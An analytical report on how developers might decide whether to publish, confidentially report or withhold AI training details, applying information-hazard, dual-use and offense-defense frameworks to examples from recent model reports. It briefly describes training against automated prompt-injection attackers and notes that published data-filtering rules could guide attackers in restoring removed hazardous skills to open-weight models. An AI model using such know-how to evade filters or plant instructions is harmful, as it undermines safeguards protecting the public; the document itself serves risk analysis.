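# Sorting machine learning training details with information-hazard, dual-use research and export-control frameworks

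## Training details and what a workable sorting must do

Each time a company or university finishes building a large AI model, it has to decide what to make public about how it built the model. A *training detail* is a fact about how a developer trained a model, as distinct from the trained model itself. The developer can publish a training detail, report it in confidence to a government or an outside evaluator, or keep it inside the organisation. The same detail can help a university group reproduce a result, a regulator check a safety claim, a competitor catch up, and an attacker build a tool. Developers have no agreed rule for deciding which details to publish, report in confidence or keep internal.

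Three frameworks from fields that have dealt with dangerous knowledge for longer are candidates for sorting training details. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's typology of information hazards classifies true information by how its spread could cause harm. The United States policy on dual-use research of concern identified life-sciences work whose results someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm. A policy on dangerous gain-of-function research replaced it in July 2026. Export-control law can require a licence to share technical information about listed goods with foreigners, unless that information is already public.

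### What a training run is

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, its weights or parameters, together with an architecture, the fixed layout that determines how those numbers combine with an input. Training sets the numbers. They start out random. The developer feeds in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), the model predicts each next token, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong the predictions were. A program called the optimiser then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form one step is

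θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜgₜ

where θₜ stands for the weights after t steps, gₜ for the slope of the loss on the current batch of text, and ηₜ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the nudge. Real optimisers also keep a memory of earlier steps and slowly shrink the weights, and developers usually vary the learning rate over the run on a schedule.

The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six openly released models, gives a sense of the scale. The largest model has about 375 billion parameters, of which some 23 billion are active for any one token. Its pre-training, the stage that supplies most of a model's knowledge and uses most of the compute, took 450,000 steps of roughly 34 million tokens each. Mid-training continued the same prediction task on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text and taught the model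 to handle much longer documents. Post-training then improved particular skills, largely through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks in an environment such as a sandboxed computer or a search engine, a verifier scores the outcome, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

A training run produces a file containing the model's final weights. For the largest K2 model, this file takes up 758 gigabytes, and anyone who has it can run the model or train it further. The run also produces checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), logs, and a good deal of knowledge about what worked.

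That knowledge is expensive to acquire but easy to share. Because a full-size training run costs so much, developers settle its main choices beforehand by testing small models. To choose a batch size, the K2 Team trained small models of three widths at two batch sizes and nine learning rates, 54 runs in all. Halving the batch size lowered the final training loss by 2.7 to 5.1 per cent, but the gain on held-out text was much smaller and disappeared at one width. Based on these results, the team halved the batch size for its largest model. A reader of the report can use the resulting number without repeating the experiments, though it may not suit a different design. The K2 Team borrowed in the same way. Its first target for the batch size came from DeepSeek-V3, an earlier Chinese model, and three of its smaller models copy their depth, width and attention layout from Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

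### The eight sample details and the weights

This report applies all three frameworks to the same eight training details. The details differ in size, in the resources needed to discover them, and in who could use them.

1. Total training compute is the number of arithmetic operations the run consumed; a rival can infer from it what budget a given level of ability demands, and a regulator can hold it against a legal threshold.
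2. Architecture and parameter count describe the network's layout and size, which any team building its own model can copy outright.
3. Optimiser settings and the learning-rate schedule fix how each step moves the weights; they help most where a team can pay for one large run but not for the trial runs before it.
4. Rules for filtering hazardous material out of the training data are the word lists, classifiers and cut-offs that remove, say, instructions for culturing a pathogen; other developers could adopt them, and someone who wanted the dangerous skill could read them as a list of what to put back.
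5. The reinforcement-learning recipe consists of the rewards and the task environments; a competitor could use it to reproduce a model's skill at coding, and an attacker could adapt it to train a harmful skill into an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download).
6. Know-how for keeping a run stable on many thousands of chips covers hardware failures and sudden jumps in the loss; only an organisation with a very large cluster, usually a big company or a state, has much use for it.
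7. Records of failed runs document what the developer tried and dropped; a competitor can skip the same dead ends, and a safety researcher can look through them for early signs of trouble.
8. The bare fact that a method works at scale is a single sentence with no recipe attached; it is useful to anyone deciding where to put a research budget, because it removes the doubt about whether the effort can pay off.

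Training details can be compared with the trained weights, which are a product of the run rather than a fact about it. Anyone who has the weights can skip most of the work. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built from the weights of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model that had already been through general pre-training. Composer 2's developers continued the pre-training on data made up mostly of code, then applied their own reinforcement learning.

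Weights are also easier to guard than training details. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with its flagship model in September, describes encryption and tighter access controls for Astra's checkpoints. No comparable measure exists for a learning rate, which an engineer can remember and take to a new employer without copying anything.

### Two disclosure documents of 2026

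The Astra card can represent the closed end of current practice, though it is no longer OpenAI's newest. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed a successor's card in November in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The open-weight example is *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek-AI's technical report on two models whose weights the Chinese developer released. The comparison uses the larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

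| Training detail | GPT-6 Astra: system card | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: technical report |
|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | Absent from the account of training | No total in the account of the set-up, but a reader can calculate one |
| Architecture and parameter count | Absent from the account of training | Detailed layout; 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion active |
| Optimiser settings and schedule | Absent from the account of training | Optimisers, momentum, weight decay, batch size, peak and final learning rates |
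| Rules for filtering hazardous material | A pipeline that reduces personal information, without its rules | Removal of auto-generated web text; no hazard rule in the account of the data |
| Reinforcement-learning recipe | The fact that such training teaches reasoning | An outline: algorithm, type of reward model, sandbox system |
| Stability know-how | Absent from the account of training | Two techniques, with settings |
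| Records of failed runs | Absent from the account of training | Loss spikes and a fix that did not last, in summary |
| Bare fact that a method works at scale | Yes, for one safety method | Yes, for several methods |

OpenAI covers data and training in two short paragraphs. One mentions diverse datasets and a filtering pipeline, and the other explains that reinforcement learning teaches the model to reason before it answers. The card's one clear disclosure from the list of eight is in the safety results. OpenAI reports that it trained the model against an automated attacker, and that resistance to indirect prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads) rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent. OpenAI presumably thought of this passage as safety reporting, which it is, but a rival laboratory can also learn from it that the approach works on a frontier model, though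 not how to carry it out.

DeepSeek-AI discloses far more. It reports using the Muon optimiser for most of the weights, with momentum 0.95 and weight decay 0.1. It also reports that batches grew to 94.4 million tokens and that the learning rate peaked at 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ and ended at a tenth of that. DeepSeek-AI gives less detail about reinforcement learning. It names the algorithm and explains that a model judges answers against written rubrics where no simple check exists, but it refers readers to its earlier papers for many settings.

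The passage on stability is the most surprising to find in print. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. The loss kept spiking during training, and going back to an earlier checkpoint helped only for a while. The engineers traced the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. They found two remedies. One computes the routing with a slightly older copy of the weights. This takes about 20 per cent more time while it is active, so the system turns it on only after a spike. The other caps certain internal values at 10. DeepSeek-AI says it has no full theory of why either works. Engineering knowledge of this kind can evidently be valuable even when it is poorly understood and fits in a paragraph.

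The missing compute total raises a different difficulty. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

The rule leaves out post-training and some of the compute used to process long documents, so the true figure is probably higher, but the estimate is close enough for a competitor to budget from. A developer that publishes the parameter count and the number of tokens has therefore more or less published the compute, even if it withholds the compute figure itself. A sorting that considers each detail separately will miss this.

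Neither document's account of the training data includes a rule for removing hazardous material. Of the eight details, such a rule is the most directly related to safety. DeepSeek-AI may not filter for hazards at all, while OpenAI may filter but prefer not to explain how, and an outsider cannot tell from these passages.

Some of the contrast comes from the type of document, since a system card exists to report risk tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, opens with findings on weapons, hacking and misuse. Like OpenAI, Anthropic wrote only briefly about training in its card for the earlier Claude Opus 5, where the heading on training data and process shares a page with the headings on crowd workers and usage policy.

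Closed developers also release facts about training through other channels, at least when a law, an incident or an argument about oversight gives them a reason to. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a document under the European Union's AI Act, covers the types and quantities of training data, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) is the equivalent for Claude Opus 5. In a post on the path to Astra, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused certain training for two weeks after a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, and that it restarted a large reinforcement-learning run on 28 August. Halted runs are different from failed ones, but records of the two overlap. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197* that OpenAI has also published figures over time for its base models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, and proposed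 the measure as an aid to pacing the frontier.

The K2 Team has disclosed more than DeepSeek-AI's report does. Remarking that developers rarely release the data and decisions behind open-weight models, the team released 380 checkpoints, the logs of 58 training runs, 21.6 terabytes of training data and the code for each stage. Its report also describes a reinforcement-learning recipe that went wrong. Training the smallest model on mathematics alone made its outputs lose their variety, so the team switched to alternating mathematics with coding. Much of the material that any sorting of training details would cover is therefore already public, at least for models somewhat behind the best.

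### Five tests for a sorting

A framework must meet five requirements before a developer can rely on it. The simplest is *coverage*, which means it gives an answer for each of the eight details, including an awkward item like a one-sentence fact. Another is *agreement*, which means informed people who apply it separately reach the same verdict. Agreeing on a label isn't enough, because an engineer and a lawyer might both call a reinforcement-learning recipe sensitive and still disagree about whether to publish it.

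*Separation* means that details with different risks get different answers. Marking all eight as having both good and bad uses would be accurate but wouldn't help a developer. *Timeliness* means that the answer comes early enough to make a difference. DeepSeek-AI's two stability techniques have been public since mid-2026, so a verdict against publishing them would now change nothing. The last test, *authority*, is whether someone has the power to act on the answer. OpenAI, DeepSeek-AI and the K2 Team work in the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, respectively, so a verdict that binds one of them may not bind the other two.

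Meeting one test can make another harder to meet. A blanket answer improves coverage but reduces separation. Finer categories improve separation but give reviewers more boundaries to disagree about, and a longer review by more experts may resolve those disagreements too late. Some failures are also more serious than others. A framework without legal force can still help a developer who chooses to follow it, but one that provides no answer can't help even a willing developer. The weights are a useful test case because they are a single identifiable file with an owner and an obvious use. A framework that can't classify them clearly is unlikely to do so for a learning-rate schedule.

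## Bostrom's classes of information hazard applied to training details

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm directly or enables someone to cause it. The paper names more than thirty such hazards, from learning the score of a football match too early to obtaining the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. Bostrom sorted them by how the information reaches people and by what kind of harm follows. He intended the two schemes to be used together, so a single disclosure can carry several labels.

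Some machine-learning researchers, including Weidinger and colleagues (2021) in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, apply the term "information hazard" to what a model outputs, such as private data reproduced from its training text. In this section, the term applies to what people disclose about how they built a model.

### How the information travels and what harm it does

Bostrom distinguished six modes of transfer. A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without a detailed specification. The idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and even a demonstration that something is possible can make others more likely to attempt it. An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws attention to information that is already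 public. An adversary has many ways of doing harm to search through, and pointing out the most effective ones shortens the search. Clumsy suppression can also draw attention to an idea, because the adversary may infer that it is valuable if someone is concealing it.

The other modes are less direct. A *template hazard* comes from an example that people can imitate, such as a firm's processes or organisational structure. A *signalling hazard* comes from what a statement or action reveals about the sender. An *evocation hazard* comes from how information is presented, as when a vivid description triggers a state of mind that a dry account of the same event would not.

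Most of the classes by effect have little bearing on training details, since they deal with matters like disappointment and bad role models. Four of them do matter here:

- *Competitiveness hazard* is the risk that a competitor gains from information and so weakens one's own position. Nobody has to intend any harm. The loss of intellectual property is a special case.
- *Enemy hazard* is the risk that information makes an enemy or potential enemy stronger and therefore more threatening.
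- *Development hazard* is the risk that progress in a field raises technological, organisational or economic capabilities in a way that has bad consequences, regardless of who is competing with whom.
- *Artificial intelligence hazard* is the risk from a computer program whose threat lies mainly in its cognitive sophistication, rather than in any machinery it controls at the start.

Bostrom reserved the last class, artificial intelligence hazard, for threats from the program itself, so it covers the finished model rather than the details of how it was trained. He wrote that AI risks can also enter his scheme through development hazard, as risks from any other dangerous technology do. A fact that helps someone build a dangerous model is therefore a development hazard.

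Bostrom called the line between development and enemy hazards somewhat vague. The risk is adversarial if a technology strengthens a particular rival, and developmental if it could lead to accidents or to abuse by a wide range of people. Some technologies pose both kinds of risk.

### Placing the eight details

Bostrom's paper predates large language models and discusses no training detail, so the placements below are inferences from his definitions.

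| Training detail | Mode of transfer | Class by effect |
|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | Data, signalling | Competitiveness |
| Architecture and parameter count | Data, idea | Competitiveness, development |
| Optimiser settings and schedule | Data, attention | Competitiveness, development |
| Rules for filtering hazardous material | Attention, data | Enemy, development |
| Reinforcement-learning recipe | Idea, data | Competitiveness, enemy, development |
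| Stability know-how | Template, idea, data | Competitiveness, enemy |
| Records of failed runs | Data, signalling | Competitiveness, embarrassment |
| Bare fact that a method works at scale | Idea | Competitiveness, development |
| *For comparison: the weights* | Data | Competitiveness, enemy, development, artificial intelligence |

*Total training compute* is a specific number, but nobody can build anything from it. A rival can learn from it how much compute a given level of ability takes. It also reveals how much hardware the developer has, so it is classed as a signalling hazard as well as a data hazard. Parameter and token counts pose the same hazards because a rival can work out the total from them.

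*Architecture and parameter count* include both ideas, such as routing each token to a few sub-networks, and data, such as the exact number of parameters. The developer that paid for the design loses some of its lead when others copy it. A more efficient design is also a development hazard because it makes training cheaper for everyone, whatever they want the model for.

*Optimiser settings* fall mostly under data hazard. A published learning rate has no obvious connection with any particular misuse. The choice of optimiser also falls under attention hazard. DeepSeek-AI did not invent the Muon optimiser, but by reporting that it used Muon on a very large model, it showed other developers which of many published methods is worth their time.

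*Rules for filtering hazardous material* are sensitive mainly because they show which documents experts most want to keep out of a model. The documents themselves may all be on the web already. Bostrom warned that the better defenders identify their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an adversary, and this also applies to a list of filtered documents. The exact cut-offs are a data hazard because someone could use them to get material past the filter. This is the only one of the eight details for which commercial loss is a minor concern.

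A *reinforcement-learning recipe* falls into three classes by effect because competitors, hostile states and individual attackers could each put it to use.

*Stability know-how* is the only detail that fits the template class well. Much of it is routines, such as who watches the loss overnight and when to restart from a checkpoint, which an organisation can imitate without seeing them written down. DeepSeek-AI's two remedies differ because each is a short, explicit idea, and the cap of 10 is data. Enemy hazard applies only to states and other organisations with a very large cluster.

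Records of failed runs may embarrass the developer as well as help its competitors, and Bostrom has a class for reputational damage from disclosed facts. Releasing all the logs can also create what he called an information-burying hazard, where irrelevant material makes relevant material harder to find. A safety researcher looking for early signs of trouble may be better off with a summary than with the full logs.

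The bare fact that a method works at scale is almost a textbook idea hazard, similar to Bostrom's example of a demonstration that a nuclear bomb is possible. The label applies whether the method makes models more dangerous or less. The one clear instance in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra concerns training against an automated attacker, and a rival that copied this method would probably end up with a safer product.

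The *weights* are the easiest to place, since they are data in Bostrom's sense. He counted a genome as data even though, like a file of weights, it makes no claim that could be true or false and so arguably isn't true information.

### Where the classes give way

The distinction between data and ideas is clear for a virus, because a person can know how a virus kills without having its sequence, but it is hard to apply to a reinforcement-learning recipe. A full recipe would include DeepSeek-AI's outline plus the rubrics a model uses to judge answers, the weight of each reward, the order of the tasks and the software for every environment. The rubrics are text, the environments are working programs, and the order of the tasks may fit in a sentence. The K2 Team's remedy of alternating mathematics with coding is general enough to count as an idea, but another team could use it without further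 detail.

The hazard also depends on the reader. Bostrom's account of idea hazard assumes a suitably prepared developer who can work out the details. A frontier laboratory needs only the idea of a model-as-judge scheme, because it can find good settings by running its own trials. A small team that can't afford the trials needs the settings themselves. The same paragraph of a technical report can therefore be a complete guide for some readers and nearly useless to others, and a label on the paragraph doesn't record that difference.

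Calling information hazardous also leaves open whose risk is meant. Bostrom noted that when the police learn where a criminal is hiding, the criminal faces an information hazard although the public gains. Similarly, a developer could truthfully label records of failed runs a competitiveness hazard to itself, then withhold them from a regulator who needs them. Bostrom observed that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and quoted Arthur Kantrowitz's essay on secrecy and national security, which argues that insiders use secrets for personal advancement.

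The typology does well on *coverage*, one of the five tests from the first section, because every detail, including the one-sentence fact, falls into at least one class. It is also *timely*, since an engineer and a security specialist could label all eight details in an afternoon, before the training run begins. Attention hazard still applies after publication, when a decision to highlight a technique may matter.

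*Agreement* is more doubtful, because two careful people could differ over whether a recipe is an idea or data, whether a foreign company is a competitor or a potential enemy, and whose standpoint to take. *Separation* is poor, because competitiveness hazard and data hazard each apply to seven of the eight details. The combinations of labels differ, but no combination indicates whether to publish or withhold a detail. The typology has no *authority* of its own, so OpenAI, DeepSeek-AI and the K2 Team could all adopt it, but nobody could require them to.

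The main objection follows from this poor separation. The typology names ways of causing harm without giving their size, a threshold above which a developer should withhold details, or a method for weighing harm against benefit. It has labels for both the risk that a competitor will save a few weeks and the risk that someone will build a weapon. Bostrom wrote at the outset that he would only catalogue the ways information can cause harm, and that drawing policy conclusions would first require asking how common and serious the harms are and how they compare with the benefits. He thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing.

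That reply is a good defence of the paper, which provides the survey it promised, but it helps a developer less, because they still have to find the missing parts elsewhere. Bostrom did point out that there are options besides suppressing information and doing nothing. One can invest less in producing some kinds of information, choose a safer format, or supply more information where the danger comes from a partial account.

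### Adding size and audience

Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, tried to supply some of those parts. His "forbidden knowledge" is knowledge that people consider too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce or share, a concept he regarded as close to Bostrom's. He proposed rating it on five scales: the magnitude of the possible harm, how soon it could occur, ease of access, the skill needed, and how aware people are of the misuse. The low and high ends of each scale have short descriptions. Magnitude, for example, runs from minor harm to individuals up to major harm to societies.

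The scales are a start, but they have no numbers and no rule for combining them. The "ease of access" scale is also confusing because it measures difficulty. Its low end describes commercially available technology, and its high end describes classified knowledge and hardware that is difficult to obtain. Two reviewers who read that row differently would reach opposite ratings.

Hagendorff's ladder of availability is more useful for training details because it replaces the contrast between idea and data with a series of steps. The steps run from an idea through a concept paper, pseudocode, a detailed paper, training data, trained models and source code to a ready-made product. As more details become public, a third party needs less expertise to reproduce the work. A reinforcement-learning recipe can be placed on whichever step matches what the developer releases. Hagendorff treated the presence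 or absence of hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, as a further dimension. His example of a partial release was Pluribus, a poker program whose developers published pseudocode but withheld the complete program to protect online poker.

The ladder places source code above trained models. This order suits a small model that a student could retrain, but it is outdated for a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Few people could afford to train such a model from the code, whereas anyone with enough hardware can run the weights immediately.

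Hagendorff argued that because machine learning has countless uses, restricting foundational research makes no sense, and only very specific strands of applied research are reasonable targets. On that view, a developer could publish its architecture, optimiser settings and stability know-how, but would review filtering rules and any recipe for a plainly harmful skill more closely. This distinction does sort training details, although general methods can also contribute to the development hazards that worried Bostrom.

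In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) first considered who might misuse information. They noted that even perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons is useful only to something like a large state, whereas a single person could exploit a flaw in a banking program. Knowing how to keep training stable is more like the nuclear case, while a recipe for adding a harmful skill to an open-weight model is more like the banking flaw.

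They concluded that easily discovered information can be shared if the likely misusers are few and highly sophisticated, because those misusers either know it already or will soon find it. If the likely misusers are many and unsophisticated, publishing even an easy finding can be risky, because many of them would never have made it alone. Applied to the eight details, this reasoning favours publishing a learning-rate schedule and withholding a list of hazardous texts, a result the typology alone could not produce.

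Lewis and colleagues offered further rules of thumb. Information is highly hazardous only if it adds a significant capacity for harm to what is already widely available, so the assessment depends partly on what people could obtain without it. When a project needs several pieces of knowledge, the one hardest to discover is the most dangerous, and it may be a tacit skill rather than a published result. Information that can replace a scarce resource deserves special care. Uncertainty about the hazard is usually a reason for caution.

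These rules can conflict. A well-funded laboratory can easily find optimiser settings itself, which is a reason to publish them, but publication would also spare poorly funded readers expensive trial runs, which is a reason to withhold them. Lewis and colleagues gave no weights for settling such conflicts and doubted that anyone could draw clear lines around hazardous information.

They also described a case in which secrecy backfired. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They got permission to publish without depositing the genetic sequence, since a malicious reader might use it to make the toxin. Withholding the sequence also limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received strains, they found that an existing antitoxin worked after all. Secret filtering rules could let similar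 errors go uncorrected, because outsiders have little chance of noticing if a developer's filter misses an important category of text or removes harmless chemistry by mistake.

Researchers often do not have to choose between publishing a training detail and withholding it entirely. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, in their taxonomy of risks from sharing biological information, remarked that with some ideas nearly all the benefit comes from telling one key researcher. The equivalent for a training detail is reporting it in confidence, an option that Bostrom's classes do not cover separately.

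### Two organisations that wrote rules

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, replaced case-by-case sorting with a default. Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, explained in *2018 update our new research directions* that most of its results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

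Soares had other reasons besides the fear of a leak. Researchers reported thinking more freely in closed sessions, because they could have an idea first and worry about its consequences later. Soares also considered it very hard to predict what an abstract insight will lead to. In his example, the discoverer of interval arithmetic could share it safely, because it tracks rounding errors and does nothing to speed up ordinary computing. Probability theory can't classify a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Someone with a new idea may not know whether it is safe to share, so Soares favoured waiting, possibly for a very long time.

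He expected secrecy to make hiring, outside feedback and fundraising harder, to deprive other researchers of some useful insights, and to take effort to maintain. He also conceded that the longer MIRI waited, the more likely others were to find the same results and duplicate the work. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought the step useful if only because it would generate data about the consequences.

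MIRI's rule would keep all eight training details internal at first. Filtering rules and records of failed runs would be the strongest candidates for release, since other developers could use them to make models safer. But one of them also looked the most dangerous as an attention hazard. The rule requires a safety benefit but sets no limit on the accompanying risk, so it doesn't determine whether that detail should be released.

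The rule's effects are hard to judge. In a 2024 strategy update, MIRI dated its engineering-heavy research to 2017–2020 and wrote that, after several years of exploring other options, it had made policy and communications its top focus. This change presumably left less research for the rule to cover, whether or not it formally remained in force. The rule also yielded little of the data Clark had hoped for, because nobody can compare unpublished results with what open publication would have produced.

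Conjecture, an AI safety company, wrote a more detailed rule. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers only information that could speed up progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities or better. It lists five presumptive hazards:

1. code that trains networks faster;
2. a new technique that does so;
3. a new theory that leads to such techniques;
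4. the fact that Conjecture has used a published technique for this purpose;
5. the fact that Conjecture is interested in using one.

The last two are attention hazards in Bostrom's sense. Under the fourth, DeepSeek-AI would have had to keep quiet about Muon.

The list does distinguish between the eight details. It covers optimiser settings that speed up training, efficient architectures and the bare fact that a method works, but it doesn't obviously cover a compute total. Rules for filtering hazardous material fall outside the policy because knowing how to remove texts about pathogens doesn't advance AGI. A company worried about misuse by individuals would need a different list.

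Conjecture assigned each project one of three levels: *secret*, for named individuals; *private*, for a defined group that can include outsiders; and *public*. These correspond fairly well to keeping a detail internal, reporting it in confidence and publishing it. The case for the strictest level rests on simple arithmetic. If each of n people independently keeps a secret with probability p, the chance that all of them keep it is

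P = pⁿ.

If 30 people are each 99 per cent reliable, their overall reliability is 74 per cent. It falls to 21 per cent if each is 95 per cent reliable, and to 4 per cent if each is 90 per cent reliable.

Conjecture's procedure made it easier to restrict access to a project than to make it public. Anyone could ask for a new project to be secret, and the company's infohazard coordinator had to justify a refusal. Making a private project public required the consent of every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Employees who leaked on purpose faced dismissal, which gave the rule some authority, at least over Conjecture's own staff.

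According to the policy, the company chose to seal off whole repositories and projects because ideas are very hard to keep track of, knowing that this would make more material secret than necessary. A learning rate, a failed run and harmless infrastructure code would all share one secrecy level if they sat in the same project. This may be the only workable arrangement for details that an engineer can remember, but it loses most of the distinctions made by the list of five hazards.

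Other developers may rely more on judgement. A commenter in a LessWrong thread on such policies quotes Anthropic as treating no research area as automatically safe to publish. According to the quotation, Anthropic weighs each release's safety benefit against the risk of accelerating AI, and sends difficult cases to a formal review. Judging each case may suit varied material better than a list, but outsiders can't check whether the reviewers treat similar cases the same way.

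Conjecture planned quarterly reviews and promised better guidance on assigning levels after some months of trial. A shorter version, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), replaces the coordinator's named successors with job titles and omits the list of possible outside reviewers, though it still requires approval from outside reviewers. Both versions date from July 2022, before the company could have built up a record of decisions, and it doesn't appear to have published one since.

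## Estimating what one disclosure adds

Deciding whether to disclose a training detail requires identifying its class of hazard and estimating how much disclosure would add to what people could do without it. Publishing a learning rate that every capable rival already knows adds almost nothing, whatever its hazard class. Publishing a list of hazardous texts could help both attackers and other developers, so the estimate has to include both effects.

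### Who gains

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that decide whether attackers or defenders gain more from published research. It covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out accidents, military instability and the ordinary benefits of open science, so Shevlane and Dafoe offer their framework as one input to a publication decision.

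Shevlane and Dafoe's first factor is *counterfactual access*, meaning whether and how soon an actor would get the information without the disclosure. An attacker might discover it independently or learn it from another attacker. Another research group might also publish it, and researchers often cite this possibility as a reason to publish themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers should disregard it, because if every laboratory expects a rival to publish soon, all of them will publish, each with a plausible excuse. They suggested that researchers instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

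To use the research, attackers must also notice it, understand it and have whatever else the project needs, which can range from nothing to a large budget and years of experience. Some defensive knowledge also helps attackers, since the design of a detector or the filtering rules for training data can show them how to evade the detector or filter.

Together these factors imply that publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe called a "Goldilocks zone". The zone differs for each part of a publication. A scientific insight helps highly skilled groups that narrowly missed discovering it. Code helps less skilled groups, because experts could rebuild it from the paper. Weights help anyone who can't afford to train the model.

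Defenders, too, gain little from a disclosure if they already have the knowledge or cannot apply it. Their gain also depends on how many people would start working on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how much it costs to spread.

These last conditions explain why Shevlane and Dafoe warned against copying the norms of computer security. A researcher who finds a software flaw usually tells the vendor first and the public later. This works because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates distribute it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves.

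Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are even harder to replace than locks. Shevlane and Dafoe described criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising one another by voice. Software might detect the fake, but it could require monitoring calls and could wrongly flag real ones, and attackers can train their systems to evade it.

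Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication worsens security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They reached this view by comparing fields, without measuring any of the factors, so the size of that fraction is a matter of judgement.

### A formula for withholding

The factors fit into a simple estimate. Let H be the expected yearly harm, in money, if every harmful actor had the training detail and could use it. Let s be the share of those actors who lack it, and p the chance that an actor who lacks it could use it. T is the secrecy window in years, the time until the detail leaks, someone publishes it or another group rediscovers it. B is the total benefit lost over that window. The net value of withholding is

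V = H × s × p × T − B.

A positive V favours withholding. B covers what defenders would have done with the detail, as well as faster research and cheaper training.

The definition of p is easy to get wrong because skill affects both s and p. Suppose that 70 of 100 harmful groups could apply a detail and that 60 of those 70 would discover it unaided. The other ten skilled groups and the 30 unskilled groups lack it, so s is 0.4. Only ten of those 40 could use it, so p is 0.25 and s × p is 0.10. A reviewer who set p at 0.7, the share of all groups with enough skill, would get 0.28 and nearly triple the estimated harm.

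The next table applies the formula to two of the eight sample details. All the numbers are illustrative and come from no measurement.

| Input | Optimiser settings | Hazardous-data filtering rules |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly harm, H | $20 million | $200 million |
| Share who lack the detail, s | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Chance they can use it, p | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Secrecy window, T | 0.5 years | 2 years |
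| Harm avoided, H × s × p × T | $0.15 million | $32 million |
| Benefits lost, B | $2 million | $10 million |
| Net value of withholding, V | −$1.85 million | +$22 million |

The low values of s and p for optimiser settings reflect a guess that most groups able to pay for a large run already have good settings, and that most of the others also lack the chips. For filtering rules, the guess is that few attackers have an expert's list of what to put back into a model, but that even with the list, most would struggle to collect the texts and retrain an open-weight model on them. On these figures, a developer should publish the optimiser settings and withhold the filtering rules.

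Doubling H, s or p has the same effect on the harm avoided, so the most important input is the one with the widest range of defensible values. The table below varies one input at a time for the filtering rules. It expresses the benefits lost as a yearly rate, b, with a central value of $5 million.

| Input varied | Low value | V | High value | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | $10 million | −$8.4 million | $2 billion | +$310 million |
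| s | 0.4 | +$6 million | 1.0 | +$30 million |
| p | 0.01 | −$6.8 million | 0.3 | +$86 million |
| T | 0.5 years | +$5.5 million | 4 years | +$44 million |
| b | $1 million | +$30 million | $20 million | −$8 million |

The result depends most on the yearly harm, H. The calculation favours publication if H is below $62.5 million, and two honest experts could easily disagree by more than that about a rare attack. For the optimiser settings, withholding would make sense only if H exceeded about $267 million, more than 13 times the illustrative figure.

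If benefits are lost at a steady rate, V = (H × s × p − b) × T, so the length of the secrecy window, T, changes the size of V but not its sign. The window can change the decision if secrecy also has a fixed cost. For example, if access controls for the filtering rules cost $1 million to set up, withholding is worthwhile only if the secret lasts at least about five weeks, so measurements of how fast training knowledge spreads become relevant.

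The formula distinguishes the two details better than Bostrom's labels, under which both are data and attention hazards. But it does little to help reviewers agree, because they can apply it correctly and still reach opposite verdicts if they use different values of H.

### GPT-2 as a test

OpenAI ran something close to a trial of withholding models in 2019. In February it announced GPT-2, a language model in four sizes from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and released only the smallest. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI feared that people would use the larger models to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. It released the 355-million-parameter model in May, the 774-million one in August and the largest in November.

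OpenAI mainly withheld the weights, but also the training data. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the company hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

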